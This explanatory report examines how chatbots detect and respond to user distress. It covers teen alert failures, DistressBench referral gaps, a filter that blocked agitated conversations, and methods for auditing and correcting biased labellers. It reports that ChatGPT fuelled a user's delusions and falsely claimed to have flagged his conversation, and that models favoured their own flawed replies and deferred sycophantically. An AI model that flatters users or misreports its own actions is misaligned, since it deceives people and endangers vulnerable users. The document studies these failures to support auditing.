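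For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch and some after. The institute is part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media and takes funding from industry, including some makers of the products it rates, but it says it has full editorial independence. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert.

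Fowler (2026) gives the testers' own account in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*, reporting that some conversations lasted up to an hour. The wider testing did produce four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. After the tests, OpenAI disclosed that its systems can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. Fowler responds that the testers also saw failures well after that period.

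If the true alert rate were 10%, 13 accounts would still produce no alerts about a quarter of the time, assuming the accounts are independent. The tests therefore show that alerts are unreliable on new accounts, but not that they never arrive.

The institute suggests that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. The four alerts fit that explanation, but the older accounts also had more conversations in which the system could detect a problem. A delay in activation would also make alerts more likely on older accounts. Testing an account that had been linked for weeks but used only for homework would help separate these explanations.

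With a history requirement, the controller could also be at fault when an alert comes too late. To avoid alarming parents over a single misread joke, a designer might have the system alert a parent only after the labeller has flagged conversations on five different days. If a teenager disclosed a crisis on the first day, the parent would get no alert that day, even if the labeller had flagged every message correctly. Retraining the labeller would not help the teenager, because the delay comes from the controller.

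ChatGPT's replies don't show whether a separate labeller detected the crisis, because the model that writes the replies can detect a problem that never reaches the alert system, or miss one that does. Fowler reports that after the launch, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. However, on prompts for which clinical reviewers wanted a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a particular kind of clinician also fell, from 68% to 58%.

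The same tests include an example involving age rather than distress. Testers used accounts registered to adults and repeatedly wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this, but the label that controlled the accounts' protections did not change, and they stayed in adult mode. OpenAI estimates age with a machine-learning model separate from the chat model, using signals such as account age, activity times and conversation topics.

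### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI tested what models do after they recognise a crisis in *DistressBench*. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm, and edited a list of requirements for each one, such as acknowledging a particular kind of distress or offering a specific crisis service. The researchers ran 25 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on every conversation three times. Three further calls to language models then judged whether the final reply met each requirement.

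Rein and colleagues measure the gap between recognition and action as a conditional probability:

G = P(at least one resource requirement missed | every recognition requirement met).

Across all models, replies met every recognition requirement in 36,337 conversations but missed a resource requirement in 12,824 of those, so G is 35.3%. G is 15.9% for the highest-scoring model, Muse Spark 1.2. On a subset labelled by clinicians, G was 38.0% with the clinicians' labels and 38.6% with the automated judges' labels, so the judges did not create the gap.

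In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported for TIME that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". This overstates the finding, because a reply that urges someone to call a therapist can still miss a requirement to name a crisis line. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed requirement. A language model coded them, and a researcher checked a sample.

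| What the conversation offered | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service | 77.0% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

Applying the last row to the 35.3% implies that about 2% of recognised crises received no referral of any kind. Incomplete referrals were more common. In about a fifth of the multi-turn conversations in the sample, the model had offered help earlier but left it out of the final reply, which was the only one the judges scored.

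These failures occur after the product has recognised the user's state. If the same failure occurred in a system with a separate labeller, the label "in crisis" would be correct but the chosen action would still be inadequate, so a more accurate labeller would not fix it.

The models also tended to prefer their own replies despite what they had left out. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of them their own failed reply beside one that met the requirement, without saying which was which, and asked which was better. They then stated the requirement and asked which reply met it. Failures in which the model could identify the complying reply but did not prefer it accounted for 85% of the lost score, weighted by importance, while failures in which it could not tell the replies apart accounted for 4%. A model might prefer a reply without a crisis line because it favors smooth conversation, or because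 it judges the seriousness of the situation differently. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations or establish whether the clinicians or the models were right.

DistressBench has no hidden state label, and its judges inferred recognition from the reply, so they could mark a model as having missed a crisis that it recognized but did not name. Clinicians disagreed more about recognition than about anything else, partly because their instructions did not specify whether a reply had to name the distress or could just act on it. The distress is also explicit in 77% of the conversations, which makes it easier to recognize.

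Models recognise distress less reliably when it appears inside another request. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. In Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says that models are poor at detecting distress in such cases and still help with the task. This failure occurs before the model assigns a label to the user's state. It might reflect a preference for easy exchanges, or simply a tendency to do whatever the user asks.

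### A filter that reacted to agitation

In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts, or 7.5%. A separate filter seems to have caused this. Forty-six conversations ended with an empty reply on all three attempts, each at the same turn every time, whereas the model's written replies varied between attempts. Empty replies also took a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 16.8 seconds for written ones. Rein and colleagues could not determine whether the filter belonged to Anthropic, which developed the model, or to the service they used to access it.

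The filter blocked 34.2% of attempts in a category of escalating conversations and 15.3% in one about uncontrolled anger. It blocked only one of 120 attempts about suicidal thoughts and one of 120 about suicide planning. Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter responds to agitation more than to danger.

However, the same study found that, across all subjects, the filter blocked 17.8% of attempts in which the user was planning harm, compared with 2.4% of those in which the user was only contemplating it. The filter may therefore respond to some kinds of plan, perhaps including plans to hurt other people, while letting conversations about suicide through. Outsiders can't see its scores or instructions, so they can only compare such patterns.

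The filter also distorted a comparison between two versions of the model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher overall than Fable 5 (0.716 against 0.694) because the filter left far fewer of its replies empty, and empty replies counted as zero. On the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored lower (0.726 against 0.749).

### Flags in Allan Brooks's conversations

In May 2025, ChatGPT spent weeks encouraging a user named Allan Brooks to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages.

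The flags concern what ChatGPT wrote, not Brooks's mental state. They come from a later analysis of the transcripts, so they do not establish that OpenAI's live systems raised a flag at the time. They do suggest that the text contained usable warning signs. If similar tools had been running, a controller could have acted on those signs without inferring how Brooks felt.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation. It replied that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that it had also submitted one itself. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether an automatic system has raised a flag. A chatbot's account of how a company has labelled a user, even a detailed one, is therefore not reliable evidence.

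Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team that the experience had had "a severe psychological impact" on him. After an automated exchange, he received a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He objected that he was reporting serious harm, and received another generic message. OpenAI's replies did not address the problem, even though Brooks had stated it plainly and no labeller had to infer it.

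Human review can be a bottleneck even when the software works. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. A company with few reviewers has a reason to set a strict threshold so that fewer cases reach them. To an outsider, the strict threshold would look the same as a labeller biased towards "calm".

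### What outsiders cannot tell

An outside tester can count how often an expected alert arrives, but that rate depends on several steps. Suppose alerts arrive in 20% of the cases that warrant one. The labeller might catch every case while the controller and the notification system pass on only a fifth of them, or the labeller might catch only a fifth and the rest of the system pass on all of those. Parents would see the same thing either way, but the labeller needs repair only in the second case.

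Published error rates would show how often the labeller is wrong, and in which direction, if they covered both flagged and unflagged conversations. Most missed cases are in the unflagged group, which outsiders cannot search. The rates would also need to come from ordinary traffic, because tests built from hard cases, such as those in the GPT-5 addendum, do not show how often users encounter each kind of error.

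Knowing the alert threshold would show whether a missed alert came from the labeller misreading the user or from the company's choice of cut-off. If a distressed teenager scores 0.68 and the system sends alerts at 0.70, the labeller's reading was nearly high enough and the company has chosen a strict cut-off. A score of 0.05 would point to the labeller instead. The right cut-off depends on the relative harm of misses and false alarms, and a company that publishes no threshold doesn't disclose how it weighs them.

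Logs would show where a particular case failed if they recorded the label, its score, the version of the labeller, the action the controller chose and whether that action was carried out. For the teen alerts that never arrived, such records could show whether the labeller missed the crisis, a history requirement or activation delay held back the alert, or the message failed to reach the parent. Privacy limits who can read these records, since they describe people at vulnerable moments, but a company could give an auditor a sample with names and conversation text removed, or let the auditor read the text under supervision.

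A consumer app can add routers, filters and account settings that are missing from the programming interface most evaluators use, so access to the model alone is not enough to determine how the app behaves. Rein and colleagues tested models through such an interface, so their results do not show how ChatGPT's router would have treated the same conversations. Transluce obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how consumer apps and programming interfaces differ.

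According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. A count of alerts sent would reveal little about bias, because a low count could mean that few users are in danger or that the system misses most of those who are.

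## How to test a labeller for conversational bias

A team that runs its own labeller can rerun it on the same conversation with one detail changed and see whether the label changes, which outside testers of ChatGPT cannot do. A few hundred such comparisons can reveal a conversational bias that ordinary accuracy figures don't show. To find out which labels are wrong, the team also needs independent evidence of how some users felt.

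### Collecting reference labels

Private self-reports make the best reference labels for a controller that offers comfort. Right after a chat, the team could ask a random sample of consenting users to rate their distress on the labeller's scale.

The sample has to include conversations that the labeller left unflagged, because those contain the misses. Suppose a labeller flags 300 of 10,000 conversations. The team asks users from 100 flagged and 400 unflagged conversations whether they were distressed, and 80 of the flagged users and 12 of the unflagged users say they were. The 400 unflagged conversations represent 9,700, so the labeller missed about 291 distressed users (3% of 9,700) and caught about 240 (80% of 300), which gives a sensitivity of about 45%. Pooling the reports without this weighting would give 80/92, or 87%. The 45% estimate depends heavily on the 12 distressed users in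 the unflagged sample, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 59%, so further reports should come mainly from unflagged conversations.

For each level of reported distress, the team should then count how many labels were too mild and how many were too severe. The coding scheme in *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) would suit this. Raters recorded whether a chatbot's reply contained a certain behaviour and, if it did, rated its strength from 1 to 4. Applied to labels, the scheme would distinguish severe distress labelled "calm" from severe distress labelled "mild". The difference matters because a controller might offer some help after "mild" but none after "calm".

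A labeller will miss some feelings because the text does not show them. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a useful control. Two annotators tracked speakers' beliefs and goals, utterance by utterance, in dialogues with video. Two other people did the same task using only the words, as the language models did. If people who read only the transcript miss the same distressed users as the labeller, a less biased model would not find them either.

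### Changing one detail at a time

The next step needs a few hundred stored conversations but no reference labels. It can follow the design of *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), which tested language models that judge summaries. The experiment gave the judges the same summaries with no source label, the true label, the opposite label, or a placebo, a badge that looked credible but carried no information. The verdict without a label served as the baseline. An audit of a labeller needs a placebo too, because irrelevant text can also shift a model's output, as Jain and colleagues found with synthetic conversation histories.

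| What changes | Version A | Version B | Sign of a conversational habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model is talking to | The prompt casts it as the user's assistant | The prompt casts it as an outside observer | Calmer labels in A |
| Whether the labeller also replies | It returns a label and a reply | It returns only a label | Calmer labels in A |
| How the user wants to seem | The user asks to be seen as coping, or as struggling | The user adds a neutral sentence of similar length | Labels follow the wish, or become calmer after either wish |
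| Who wrote the last reply | The prompt attributes it to the model | The prompt attributes it to another assistant | More improvement reported in A |

When comparing an assistant with an observer, the team should ask for the same hidden label in both versions. Li and colleagues' prompts, by contrast, asked for an evaluation only when the writer was a stranger.

The team can also change who will see the label. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports a similar test with factual multiple-choice questions. The researchers told four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases, and a separate check confirmed that the models had understood who would see the answer. If the same is true of labels, hiding them from users will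 not stop a labeller from deferring to what users say.

Testing both users who want to be seen as struggling and users who don't want to be seen as upset helps separate sycophancy from a preference for smooth conversation, since only sycophancy would move the label towards "distressed" for the first group. The user's wish is also weak evidence about their state. Someone who asks not to be seen as upset may be hiding distress, so a small move towards "distressed" after that request could be reasonable.

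The comparison of authors matters most for systems that use labels as rewards. If a model comforts a user and then labels the user "relieved", it is partly grading its own reply. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attribution alone can affect a grade. Ten models chose sets of story ingredients from a fixed list, then rated the sets. All the sets used the same prewritten sentences, so no model could recognise its own style. When the prompt didn't say who had chosen a set, the models showed no overall preference for their own choices, after adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges. But they rated a set 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited another language model. The effect was about the same whether the attribution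 was true or false.

The models produced this gap in different ways. Compared with its unlabelled ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to sets credited to itself and left the others almost unchanged, while GPT-5.5 gave lower scores to sets credited to another model. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the attribution raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores. An audit should therefore check each state separately and include both true and false attributions, so that it does not confuse authorship with writing style.

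### Counting the labels that flip

Suppose a team takes one turn from each of 200 conversations and has the model label it twice, first as the assistant and then as an observer. The counts below are invented.

| | Assistant: "calm" | Assistant: "distressed" |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer: "calm"** | 112 | 6 |
| **Observer: "distressed"** | 22 | 60 |

The two versions agree on 172 turns. On the other 28, the label flips when the model becomes the assistant, 22 times towards "calm" and 6 times towards "distressed". If the role had no directional effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

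χ² = (22 − 6)² / (22 + 6) = 9.1.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. With so few flips, an exact calculation based on coin-toss probabilities is safer, and it gives p = 0.004. The role lowers the share of users labelled "distressed" by 8 points, from 41% to 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 13 points.

A language model can label the same prompt differently across runs, so some labels would flip even if the role made no difference. Those flips should be about equally common in each direction, but they make a real shift harder to detect. If three-quarters of all flips go in one direction, the test needs about 30 flips for an 80% chance of a significant result. At the flip rate in this example, that takes about 210 conversations. If the labeller outputs scores, the team can average the differences between paired scores instead.

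McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but several turns from one conversation are not. In *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) compared systems that predict emotional changes. To account for this dependence, they randomly reversed the sign of the difference between systems for whole dialogues, 4,999 times, and checked how often the resulting gap was as large as the real one. They also corrected for making 72 comparisons. An audit that tests four changes on several emotions needs a similar correction, because otherwise it will probably find a "bias" by chance.

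The test shows that the role changes the labels but not which labels are right, so the team has to look up the reference labels for the 28 users. Suppose 15 of the 22 whose label became "calm", and 2 of the 6 whose label became "distressed", had privately reported distress. Casting the model as the assistant would then cause 13 more misses and 3 fewer false alarms. If only 5 of the 22 had reported distress instead, it would cause 3 more misses and 13 fewer false alarms, and the same shift towards "calm" might be an improvement.

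### Telling bias from reasonable updating

A label that changes when a user says "I'm fine" is not necessarily sycophantic, because users know a lot about their own feelings. Bayes' rule shows how far the label should move. Suppose a user's earlier messages make distress 60% likely. In similar conversations, 40% of distressed users say they are fine, compared with 80% of users who are not distressed. After "I'm fine", the probability of distress should be

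0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.43.

A labeller that stays at 0.60 gives the statement no weight, and one that drops to 0.10 gives it too much. The team can estimate the two rates from its private reports.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) used the same rule to test for sycophancy. They asked models to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a negotiation succeeding, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these answers, they calculated what the model should conclude from the evidence and compared that with its actual conclusion. The test doesn't require a known correct answer, so it also works for moral judgements.

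They also gave each model the evidence in three versions: one with no opinion, one with a named third party who believed the outcome would occur, and one with a user who believed it. The third party serves as a control, since anyone's opinion might contain information. Attributing the belief to the user instead of the third party moved the estimates further towards it in all six models for which they report this shift. The average shift would raise a 50% estimate to 76% in Llama 3.2 1B, 65% in Llama 3.2 3B, and 52% in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In GPT-4o mini, adding the third party's opinion had about four times as much effect as then attributing it to the user. Someone who compared only the no-opinion and user versions would have attributed the whole change to sycophancy.

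Average error can also hide sycophancy. Adding the user's opinion increased GPT-4o mini's error by about 0.10 on the probability scale when the model had moved too far in response to the evidence, but reduced it by a similar amount when the model had moved too little. The overall change was close to zero, so the team should report the two cases separately.

The third-party control works poorly for feelings. "I'm fine" is usually stronger evidence than a friend's "she's fine", so a labeller may be right to give it more weight. A fairer comparison keeps the speaker the same and changes whether the labeller is talking to that person. The Bayesian test is not enough either, because it only checks whether a labeller's readings are consistent with its own assumptions. A labeller that assumed distressed people never say they are fine could pass the test and still miss many of them.

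An audit that looks only for undue agreement would favour a labeller that ignores users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports a test that mixed right and wrong suggestions, in which Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from apparently reliable sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The audit therefore needs cases in which the user rightly corrects the labeller, such as "those were happy tears". The SycoDrift benchmark, described in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, marks whether each user claim is valid so that graders can tell appropriate agreement from undue agreement.

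### Measuring how long a label persists

To test for label persistence, the team needs dialogues in which the user's state changes at a known turn. It should run the labeller after each user turn, showing it only what it would have seen live, and count the turns until the label reflects the change. The set should include changes from calm to distressed and from distressed to calm, because a preference for smooth conversation would make the delays unequal. Dialogues with no change would expose a labeller that switches too readily. If the real system shows the labeller its earlier labels, the team should run the test with and without them.

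If a labeller has the same chance of keeping an outdated label on every turn, and is wrong for d turns on average, that chance is d/(1 + d). For example, an average of one wrong turn implies a chance of 0.5. The team should separately report the dialogues in which the labeller never corrects the label, since leaving them out would make it seem to correct labels faster than it does.

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, show how to build such dialogues. They planned each change in advance, had Llama 3 70B write both speakers' words and private thoughts, and kept only the conversations in which a checking model could find the planned changes. In one example, a customer learns at turn 4 that a restaurant needs a day's notice. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, then answered questions about what the speakers believed, wanted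 or felt before and after the changes.

The models identified the current state more reliably than the earlier one, which is the opposite of label persistence. But the speakers often signalled a change with phrases such as "Actually" or "I just realized", and the questions also revealed that an update had occurred. A live labeller gets no such notice, so the audit should include less explicit changes, such as a student whose answers gradually get shorter.

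Speech research gives more reason to expect a delay. Wen, Tseng and Chen's *Dual-Scale State-Space Modeling with Speaker-Wise Dynamic CRF* (2026) tested a speech model, not a language model, on two collections of recorded dialogue. In the first collection, the model recognised 79% of emotions that had stayed the same since the speaker's previous turn, but 59% of those that had changed. In the second, the figures were 66% and 42%. Emotions may be harder to read on turns where they change, so the team should also check how often the wrong label is the old one.

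One component of the speech model takes account of how emotions usually follow one another. On the first collection, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points on unchanged turns and lowered it by 1.9 points on changed turns. Overall accuracy improved because emotions usually stayed the same. A team that picks its labeller by overall accuracy may therefore pick one that is slow to detect a change in emotion. Some persistence in the labels is reasonable, since people tend to remain in the same emotional state until something disturbs it, as *Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2019) notes.

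A quick check on real conversations is the change rate, the share of consecutive turns where the emotion label changes. *Empath* (2026) uses it to study crisis counselling. If users' own reports change in 25% of turns and the labels change in 10%, the labeller probably keeps old labels too long. Even if the rates match, the labels may change at the wrong times.

The comparison must follow the same speaker from turn to turn. In the first of these speech collections, Wen, Zhang and Tan found that neighbouring turns had different emotion labels 51% of the time when the speaker changed, but only 22% when the same person continued. They also found that 134 test dialogues in a popular public collection had exact copies in its training set. A language model may also have been trained on public dialogues, so newly written ones make a safer test.

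### What logs cannot settle

Private reports are expensive, and a team may prefer to rely on the logs it already has. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a result that shows the limits of this approach. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options, each of which succeeds with some probability μ. A biased user sees a success as a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. To that user, the option appears to succeed at the rate

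ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

An unbiased user whose options really succeed at rate ν would make each choice with the same probability as the biased user, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two apart. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, the classifiers that Biechy and colleagues tried were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

The theorem concerns choices, but a similar problem arises with what users say about themselves. Suppose 30% of users write that they are distressed. It could be that 30% are distressed and all of them say so, or that 60% are distressed and half of them say so. The rest of the text may contain further clues, but the team needs outside evidence to learn what those clues mean.

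Intervention can help detect some kinds of bias. In a simulation of confirmation bias, in which users discount results that contradict their expectations, Biechy and colleagues made a favoured option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave it up but biased users kept choosing it, which made the two easy to tell apart within 16 to 27 rounds. The method fails if users have a fixed bias that hides some successes but never makes a failure look like a success. Biechy and colleagues also say nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users. Asking a random sample of users in private is gentler, though some may hide their distress there too.

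### Choosing who judges the results

The team may also want to check what the controller did with the labels, for instance whether a supportive reply simply endorsed the user's view of a quarrel. Lay raters often miss such endorsements. Chi and colleagues studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. Two clinically trained raters marked whether the replies soothed the writer, offered another perspective or endorsed the writer's interpretation. A majority vote of about three lay raters identified 18 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had marked, and correctly left 86% of the non-cases unmarked.

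With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could be from 42% to 75%. The experts agreed much less about endorsement (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about soothing (0.80), so an audit needs at least two experts and a way to settle their disagreements.

User ratings can't replace these tests. The lay raters found replies about equally helpful whether the model had played a friend or a therapist, although the friend endorsed the writer's view more often. These raters were judging replies to other people, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) raises the possibility that outsiders notice sycophancy more readily than the person being flattered. If so, users would miss even more of it than the raters did.

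Language models did better in the same study. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max each agreed fairly well with the experts' average rating on endorsement (0.65 and 0.63). A team could use such models to check many replies, provided it hides which model wrote each reply. But agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, since they can share errors, as they did when diagnosing students' mistakes.

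In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), models' descriptions of how responsive they are correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language-model judges but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the models were describing themselves, not users. Even so, a team that checked one model's labels only against other models could miss a similar gap between those labels and human judgement, so experts should review a random sample that includes cases where all the models agree.

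## How labels and policies can be corrected

A team that has collected private reports for an audit can also use them to correct its figures. There are good statistical methods for this, but they correct totals and averages, not individual users' labels. To make better decisions about individuals, the team has to change how the controller uses the labels or change the labeller.

### Recovering the true rate

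Labeller B flagged 78 of 1,000 users as distressed when 100 were. If θ is the true rate of distress, the rate of flags is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 formula for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For labeller B, this is (0.078 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.10, which is the true rate. The team can use the corrected total to plan staffing or see whether distress is rising. But B still labels the same 40 distressed users "calm", and the controller still offers them nothing.

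When distress is rare, a small error in the estimate of specificity can greatly change the estimated rate of distress. If B's specificity were 96% instead of 98%, the same 78 flags would imply that only 6.8% of users were distressed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates, and shows how to narrow it by choosing how many true cases and non-cases to check. Choosing those numbers is hard with distress, because the team doesn't know who is distressed until it asks.

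### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. It takes the average label and adds the average amount by which the labels fall short of the reports:

θ = (average label, users without a report) + (average of report − label, users with a report).

If B flags 7.8% of users, and the rate of reported distress in a random sample is 2.2 percentage points higher than the rate of flags in that sample, the corrected estimate of distress among all users is 10%. PPI++, a tuned version of this method, gives the labels less weight when they predict the reports poorly.

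Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, a labeller like B, and private reports from 200 users drawn at random. Their formulas then give these approximate 95% margins around a true rate of 10%:

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The 200 reports alone | ±4.2 |
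| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±5.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.4 |
| PPI++ | ±3.2 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the labeller, because it uses the reports only to estimate the error rates and discards what they show directly about how common distress is. Prediction-powered inference does better, but the gain is modest, since the team would need about 305 reports to get the same margin without any labels.

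Chen and colleagues found a larger gap on real data, where GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. With human votes for 10% of the comparisons, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, covering most of the possible range, while the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

The ranking can reverse when the user population changes. Suppose distress doubles to 20% after the team has collected its reports, while B's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. B now flags 13.6% of users. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects this to 20%, but prediction-powered inference still adds the old 2.2 points and gets 15.8%. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula for this reason. Its advantage depends on the error rates staying the same, which they may not if the new users express distress differently. The safest course is to keep collecting reports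 from current users, because prediction-powered inference is then valid and more precise.

### Correcting comparisons between groups

Teams often want to know more than a single rate, for instance whether distress fell after they changed the controller. Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and others introduced in 2023, replaces each user's label with a corrected value that can go into an ordinary regression:

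ỹ = g + (S/π)(y − g).

Here y is the user's report, g is a prediction of y based on the label and other known details, S is 1 if the team asked that user and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of asking that user. The method works with any kind of error in g, but the team must know π and give every user some chance of being asked.

In the audit example, the team asked 400 of 9,700 unflagged users, so π was about 1 in 24. Let g be 0.03 for all of them. Each user the team didn't ask counts as 0.03, each who reported distress as 23.55, and each who reported none as −0.70. These values add up to 291, the audit's estimate of the number of missed users. But a value of 23.55 doesn't meaningfully describe one person, so a controller cannot act on it.

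A labeller that agrees well with people still needs this correction. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models that stand in for study participants. In one set of 156 experiments, the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Agreement on the checked cases therefore cannot rule out a systematic bias in the rest.

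### How much the corrections help

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested such corrections on a large scale in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models, up to GPT-4o, label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies. They ran 2,361 comparisons, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and checked whether the model labels led to the same conclusion as human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time.

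Mixing some human labels with uncorrected model labels produced false positives in 30–38% of the comparisons where the human labels showed no difference. Corrections lowered this rate, in one case to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels, but they also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Of the 21 approaches tested, the best on average used 1,000 human labels and no model labels, and it led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. A team that finds no significant fall in distress after such a correction may have too few reports to detect one.

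Newer work is more favourable. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B classify news sentences, online comments and reports of protests by giving a probability for each category instead of a single label. Without correction, the probabilities gave more accurate regression estimates than single labels in only five of nine comparisons. After correction with a few hundred human judgements, they did so in all nine. The error fell by 3–21% with a method based on prediction-powered inference and by 1–4% with design-based supervised learning. With the second method, estimates from probabilities were also more accurate than those from human labels alone in every comparison.

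This result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because Wang and Li measured how close the estimates were, not whether they crossed a threshold for significance. Teams therefore have a reason to store "calm, 0.55" and "calm, 0.95" as different outputs, even if the controller treats them alike. The simulated walking programme also benefited from passing on probabilities, though its probabilities were correct by construction.

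### Imperfect or missing reference labels

Private reports are expensive, so a team may have ratings from ordinary annotators for many conversations but private reports for only a few. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) applies the correction twice, first using the few trusted labels to correct the annotators' ratings, then using the corrected ratings to correct the model's labels. In simulations and in tests on Wikipedia comments, this reduced error by 10–17% compared with using only the trusted labels, provided that the annotators' ratings were informative.

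Their method allows extra checks on conversations where annotators disagree, but it also requires some checks where they agree. This matters for hidden distress, since two annotators who both miss it will agree that the user is calm.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses no trusted labels. Its method needs at least three labellers whose errors are independent given the true state and the observed features of the text. Under that assumption, any agreement beyond what the features explain must come from the true state. Three yes-or-no labellers can produce eight patterns of answers, whose proportions give seven independent numbers. The method can use these to solve for seven unknowns: the true rate and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity. With a fourth labeller, there are six more independent numbers than unknowns, which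 can help test the assumption.

They tried this on 1,412 online complaints in China, some of which accused local officials of wrongdoing. They estimated how such accusations affected whether officials reported a complaint to their superiors. With expert labels, the regression coefficient was −1.04. Analyses that treated a single model's labels as correct gave coefficients between −1.87 and −0.39, while the method with three models gave −0.84. The three-model method's nominal 95% intervals contained the expert-label coefficient in 86% of resamples, compared with 98% for design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels.

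For conversational bias, the assumption most likely to fail is that the labellers' errors are independent. Three models with similar preference training may all read a polite, unhappy user as calm for the same reason, and the method would count their shared error as evidence of calm. The three models that diagnosed students' mistakes shared errors in this way. Egami and Shin suggest using labellers that are likely to make different errors, such as models from separate families and a human annotator who can't see the models' answers. They also show how to add a small set of trusted labels, which removes the need for the assumption.

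### Deciding what to do for one user

When B labels a user "calm", the chance that the user is distressed is 40 in 922, or 4.3%. Whether the controller should act on so small a chance depends on the cost of each error. It should offer help when the expected harm of a miss exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm, which happens when the probability of distress is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

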